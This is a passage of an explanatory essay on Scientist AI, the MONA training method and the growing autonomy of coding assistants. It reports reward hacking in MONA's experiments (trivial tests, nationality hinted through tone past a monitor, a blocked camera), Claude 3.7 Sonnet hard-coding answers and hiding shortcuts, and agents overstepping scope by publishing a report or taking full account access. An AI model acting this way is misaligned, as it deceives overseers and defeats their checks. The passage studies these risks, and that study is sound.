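Untrained predictors, with their random starting settings, can be sorted into groups that are about equally inaccurate. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

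The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harm would require it to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power 20,000. The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors may not be independent, because a single wrong belief about which remarks are harmful could cause all 10,000 together, and then the chance might be closer to 1 percent. According to the paper, nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice, and tests could show that *R* is large but couldn't by themselves certify that it is small.

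The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on the predictor as outside the argument's scope. The route-finding loop counts as one of these larger systems, or as misuse if the user means harm. The announcement also describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research" at LawZero.

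LawZero describes Scientist AI as still in development, and much of the system remains to be built. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that sorts text into facts and claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator. LawZero reports that in its researchers' experiments, existing language models could detect tampering with their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers say a model might be able to use such signals to tell when it is being trained, which would complicate any safety test. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million.

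### MONA's training rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning over several steps. Rohin Shah, the senior author, had earlier suggested that a planner could aim partly at properties of its plans.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with everything that follows from it:

value of a step = reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

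MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

value of a step = reward now + the overseer's approval of the step.

The approval is forward-looking because the overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, but the overseer does this without seeing what the step led to. "Myopic" describes the training, which optimizes only the current step.

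The difference appears when an early step makes a later reward easier to get. Suppose a system writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns points for passing those tests. The overseer checks that each test is valid but can't tell whether the tests are thorough. The numbers below are invented.

| Tests written in the first step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Value under ordinary training | Value under MONA |
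|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Very easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the system toward easy tests. MONA rewards easy and harder tests equally, so it doesn't push the system away from whatever kind it wrote before training. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick for this to hold. With ordinary training, developers would have to spot the easy tests and change the reward, which they can do only for tricks they recognize.

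### Three tests, and what MONA gave up

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two rules in three settings, giving both the same rewards and the same supervision.

The first experiment used the programming task and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that has since been superseded. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model scored very well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of high-quality ones. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

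In the second setting, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, which the monitor missed. It described the debt of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as very low relative to income, but warned that the thin margin of an English teacher with identical finances "needs careful consideration".

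Both versions of the model almost never triggered the monitor, so the penalties alone would not have distinguished them. Farquhar and colleagues found the difference by swapping only the nationalities in the applications. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model scored lower than the ordinary model, but about as well as possible without using nationality.

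The third setting was a grid in which a simulated agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon, the number of steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval from the overseer, the agent pushed in one box, as intended, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very inaccurate approval there was a range of horizons at which it succeeded without cheating.

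In all three settings, the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating, because Farquhar and colleagues had chosen settings where cheating increased the reward. In other tasks, MONA would reduce genuine performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and propose it for much more capable ones. They wrote this in January 2025, and AI has become far more capable since.

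### What the overseer has to do

MONA relies on an overseer who can judge each step, and it does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that looks up the expected output for each test. The overseer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to evaluate, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that this may be a severe restriction for a very capable system. The system also still gains from misleading the overseer about the current step.

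This limitation is serious for a planning tool, because a tool that returns a complete plan in one answer takes only a single step, so MONA's protection against multi-step tricks doesn't apply. Training it on approval instead of results would still help, because it wouldn't reward features that work for reasons the overseer can't see. But it could reward a plan that merely looks good, as in Arnold's dialogue about the list of cancer cures.

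The overseer must also avoid basing approval on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried a shortcut. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval instead of asking for a judgment. The model soon learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the copy picked up the hints. Approval can depend on outcomes to any degree, from an overseer's unaided prediction to a full replay of what happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

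*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the box-pushing test, starts from this problem and argues that neither half of the method is enough alone. A short-sighted agent can still find a trick that earns immediate reward, and an agent that plans ahead can influence its overseer over many steps. Richard Ngo had made a different criticism in 2020, that a model can learn to plan ahead even if short-sighted training never rewards it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and accept that MONA removes one incentive to cheat but doesn't guarantee that the model won't cheat.

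### A probability or a recommendation

Scientist AI removes the recommendation, while MONA keeps it but changes what is rewarded. A traveler using Scientist AI would have to suggest routes and ask about each one. A navigator trained with MONA would suggest turns itself, but only ones its overseer had expected to be sensible. It probably wouldn't choose the lane past the school if the overseer knew the area, but it might if the overseer knew only the map.

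The designs are therefore vulnerable at different times. Scientist AI could work as intended when its developers release it and become part of a planner later, when a user puts it in a loop. MONA can fail during development, if its designers let results influence the approval because doing so improves the scores.

The two designs might be combined. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer in MONA could delegate its predictions to a better forecaster, and Bengio wants to build an honest and accurate forecaster. But Farquhar and colleagues also warn that in the loan task, a good forecaster might notice the hints about nationality and correctly predict that the summary would lead to a high score. If the overseer asked only about the score, it would then approve the summary and reward the trick without knowing about it.

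## Coding assistants: the pressure to let a planner carry out its plans

A user can write a short loop that turns a system that only answers questions into one that acts. In the 2012 debate, Karnofsky doubted that any reasonable person would be tempted to do this with a powerful planner. Gwern later argued that most people would be, because systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. Coding assistants are the best-documented test of Gwern's claim. The first popular ones, in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program. By late 2026, many programmers were giving an assistant a whole task and letting it work alone.

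### The person as the slow step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. If a person overseeing a trading program causes half the delay in each trade, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. In Gwern's view, no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in a position to intervene.

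Suppose that a coding tool drafts a change in 2 minutes and a person needs 20 minutes to review and apply it.

| Arrangement | Minutes per change | Changes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tool drafts, person reviews and applies | 22 | 2.7 |
| Tool drafts instantly, person still takes 20 minutes | 20 | 3 |
| Tool drafts in 2 minutes, person skims for 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Tool drafts and applies, no person | 2 | 30 |

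Making the tool infinitely fast barely raises output, while removing the person multiplies it by 11. The incentive to remove the person grows as the tool gets faster. If drafting took 10 minutes, removing the person would only triple output, from 2 changes an hour to 6. The third row shows a less obvious way to give in to the same pressure, because officially a person still reviews everything.

Gwern also expects people to stop improving accuracy. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human, who was supposed to catch errors, had made one, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

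### Acting as a way to learn

Gwern's technical argument is that acting makes a system better even at giving advice. A trial comparing five drugs can give each to the same number of patients, or it can assign more patients to the drugs whose results are still hard to tell apart. The second design usually finds the best drug with fewer patients, because earlier results guide which drugs to test next. Gwern applies this to AI at every level, including choosing which parts of an input to focus on, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. In programming, an assistant that can only write code has to guess whether the code works, but one that can run it can see any error messages and try again.

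Gwern adds a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. Gwern grants that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof does not show which kind is easier to build or which is safer.

A computer scientist who replied to Gwern online thought the two kinds of system would specialize. On this view, training a model to predict a huge, fixed collection of text is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. In GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 99.9 percent of the training computation went into prediction, and a small amount of further training made it a useful chatbot. An agent could likewise be a thin layer on top of a large model that has no goals. Developers now devote a much larger share of training to reinforcement learning.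 The scientist expected companies to build useful agents and did not think that people must always be in the loop.

Someone who works in high-frequency trading accepted most of Gwern's argument but drew a milder conclusion. The trader saw many possible levels of autonomy between a system that only advises and one with complete freedom, and expected autonomy to grow smoothly as systems proved capable and safe. Trading programs, for example, already act without human approval but can take only a few kinds of action. Another participant thought trading was a special case, since any limits written for a messier job, such as managing people, would be inadequate because they would leave room for a nearest unblocked strategy.

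### When the best plan is to hand over control

The pressure Gwern describes comes from customers and competitors. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) describes another source, the plans themselves. When someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, such as money, energy and influence, the AI is one of those resources, and it is fast, clever and unusually good at reaching goals. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to make the AI an agent and give it that goal. Armstrong thought this plan would become more attractive as systems got smarter.

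In this form of edge instantiation, the extreme feature of the plan is that it transfers control to the assistant. A company might ask for the cheapest way to keep the outside code in its software up to date. The winning plan is to run the assistant every night and let it install whatever passes the tests. The company asked for low cost but did not specify who should decide what to install, so the search did not favor plans that left the decision to a person. The transfer may also be less obvious. Armstrong suggested that a tool might arrange things so that people consulted it constantly and always took its advice.

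One commenter answered that a tool could be told to produce a plan and then stop. Armstrong replied that stopping the tool does not limit the plan it has already suggested. Another reader expected future tools to develop from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents, and asked for evidence about real systems. Armstrong agreed that the argument works in a toy setting and that the question is how far it generalizes.

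The history of coding assistants doesn't settle that question, because people gave them more control for their own reasons. Another comment under Armstrong's post describes what happened better than the post does. It asks how anyone would stop people from repeatedly giving a tool a little more control when every step "seems like a good idea at the time".

### From finishing a line to working unattended

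| Date | Step | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code | Accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands | Approves each action |
| During 2025 | Assistants add plan modes | Approves a written plan before work starts |
| March 2026 | Claude Code offers "auto mode", in which a program approves the actions | Steps in when the program keeps blocking |
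| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for individuals and small teams | Reads the finished work |

Copilot worked much like a map, offering suggestions that the user could follow or ignore. Plan modes come closest to what Karnofsky had in mind. The assistant reads the code without changing it, writes out a plan, and waits for the user to approve it, reject it, or ask for another. Unlike the tool Karnofsky described, the same system then carries out the plan once the user agrees.

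The programmer Simon Willison credits new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with making such agents noticeably more useful in November 2025. By the following April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI was inviting users to give its model messy, multi-part tasks and let it plan, use tools and check its own work, instead of prompting it at each step.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away. Some developers had turned these requests off altogether with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Auto mode was meant as a safer alternative. A separate classifier reads each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's project. When it blocks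 an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

### How closely people look

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds between a user's messages, but the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

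Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in. The reasons people gave for interrupting partly support that. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, though another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In either case the person steps in after the work has begun, which is fine if Claude is changing a draft but too late if it has already deleted a database.

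Companies also build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and 73 percent of those agents' actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, while 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. The share with a person involved fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex, whose plans are hardest to judge. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic can't see any checks its customers make later.

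Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the software did ask for approval, people gave it 97 percent of the time by August 2026, up from an earlier rate of 93 percent, which Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites.

| What the person sees | How often the person objects |
|---|---|
| A single action, in ordinary use | 3% |
| A written plan, in ordinary use | 39% |
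| A planted dangerous command, in a paid test | 13.6% |
| The same, after 50 or more earlier requests | About 5% |

Most single actions are harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The test is better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who did coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, the software asked each of them to approve one clearly dangerous command, and only 143 refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. It missed only 6 of those that people refused, so adding a person behind it would have raised the total to 943.

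The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own company's code, and physicians in the radiotherapy study became choosier when a real patient was going to receive the plan. Anthropic also sells the product and had an interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. But its data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode included a serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would exaggerate the difference.

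For anyone who wants people to review plans, the most useful figure is that users reject 39 percent of them, 13 times the rate for single actions. Some of these rejections probably reflect only a preference for a different approach. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it briefly explains what the system will do and why, while a command is a line of code that makes sense only as part of a plan the user may no longer have in mind.

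### What the approved plan leaves open

After a user approves a plan, the assistant still makes most of the choices about how to carry it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. Users with more expertise in the task, who were best able to judge the work, received more of it, with about 12 actions per message compared with 5 for novices, and five times as much text.

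One of those decisions can easily be extreme without the user noticing. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an assistant to make a slow page load faster, and approves a plan to store a copy of the prices instead of looking them up each time. The assistant then has to choose how often to refresh the copy, and the page loads fastest if the copy is never refreshed. If the assistant chooses that, the shop will keep charging last month's prices, even though the plan the owner approved was sensible.

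Real assistants have done similar things with tests. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, sometimes passed a test by returning the expected answer directly instead of solving the problem, or by changing the test to match its code. Users complained that it had started hiding these shortcuts in other files, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A programmer who reads every suggested line can notice a hard-coded answer fairly easily, but it is much harder to notice in a finished change that touches thirty files and passes all the tests.

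The classifier catches some of these extremes. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to put a report on an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the whole account. Both actions would have completed the task as worded, and the classifier stopped both. But the classifier looks for dangerous actions, and setting a refresh interval isn't one, so the stale prices would probably get through.

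A company can also keep a person at the end of the process. Anthropic describes teams at Adobe and the robotics company Nuro whose agents work unattended but deliver finished changes for engineers to review. Review then becomes the slow step. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, wrote that the bottleneck in shipping software had shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The software company Opsera, which analyzed the work of more than 250,000 developers, found that changes written by AI waited 4.6 times as long for review as those written by people.

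This may be why the measured gains are so much smaller than the elevenfold increase in the invented example. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more changes. Even that may be too high, since teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive. As long as someone reads the finished change, the time this takes limits the gain, in line with Amdahl's law, and the pressure shifts to that last review.

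### How far it has gone inside the AI companies

The companies that build coding assistants are also their most eager users. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimated time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
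|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, but most tasks of both lengths still needed a person. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents managed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself wrote that "humans are still central to AI development". Some of its researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, far more than most employees cost. At those prices, the main argument for removing people is that they are slow, and saving their wages hardly matters.

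Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said in November 2026 that agents now control part of the laboratory's computing power and decide which experiments to run with it. The company has not said how large that part is, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). Kavukcuoglu also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, but insisted that full self-improvement is still far away, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

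The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much control people have given up. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its products and systems, and Google's figure for new code rose from more than 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent in April 2026. Each time, Google added that engineers had reviewed or approved the code. But an engineer might approve code after reading it carefully or just by clicking a button, and neither company's percentage measures how closely people checked the code.

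Companies appear to gain a lot by letting coding assistants act without human approval. METR, in a study Anthropic commissioned, estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed about 80 percent of that acceleration to AI's help with writing code, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the removed details could help its competitors. If the estimate is roughly right, a company that made its engineers approve every step would quickly fall behind its rivals, as Gwern predicted.

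### Errors, liability and law

Gwern listed several things that might slow the change, including regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the danger that many copies of a system could fail at once. But Gwern also wrote that "the pressure will always be there."

Errors are the most obvious reason to keep a human reviewer, and the invented coding tool shows how strong that reason is. Suppose that 2 percent of the tool's drafts do damage, that the reviewer catches 60 percent of those, and that a good change is worth one unit. Without a reviewer, 30 changes an hour yield 29.4 units, minus 0.6 times the loss from a damaging change. With a reviewer, the hourly yield is about 2.7 units, minus about 0.02 times that loss. The two are equal when a damaging change causes a loss of about 46 units. A misplaced button on a web page does much less harm than that, and a fault in a bank's payment system does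 much more.

An automatic checker greatly weakens the case for human review. If one caught 89 percent of the damaging drafts, as the classifier did with Anthropic's planted commands, and caused no delay, a damaging change would have to cost about 600 units before human review was worthwhile. Those commands were plainly dangerous, though, and a checker would do worse with subtler faults. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. A company doing this calculation may also count only its own losses. If the shop overcharges its customers by a few cents each, the customers pay for the mistake, and the company may leave that loss out.

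Liability can restore some of the incentive to have a person review changes. A company remains answerable for what its software does, and a manager who lets an assistant install its own changes will have trouble explaining that decision after an accident. Requiring a signature can help too, as it does with radiation plans. These incentives are weaker when harm is slow and thinly spread, because such harm is hard to trace to a mistake.

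In a few areas, the law requires human review. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires it for systems that recognize people at a distance, for example from their faces on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right training and authority have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act also addresses the habit of clicking "approve" by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine.

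A rule like this can keep two people in the process even when the system would be much faster without them, but it can't make them look closely. Two people who approve nearly everything will tend to approve the same mistakes. Still, checking a face match is more like reviewing one of Anthropic's written plans than approving its strings of commands. Each match is a separate question that a person can understand, and a reviewer doesn't have to answer fifty of them in an afternoon to get any work done. Most software changes fall under no such rule, and a programmer who is tired of the questions can usually turn them off in a settings file.
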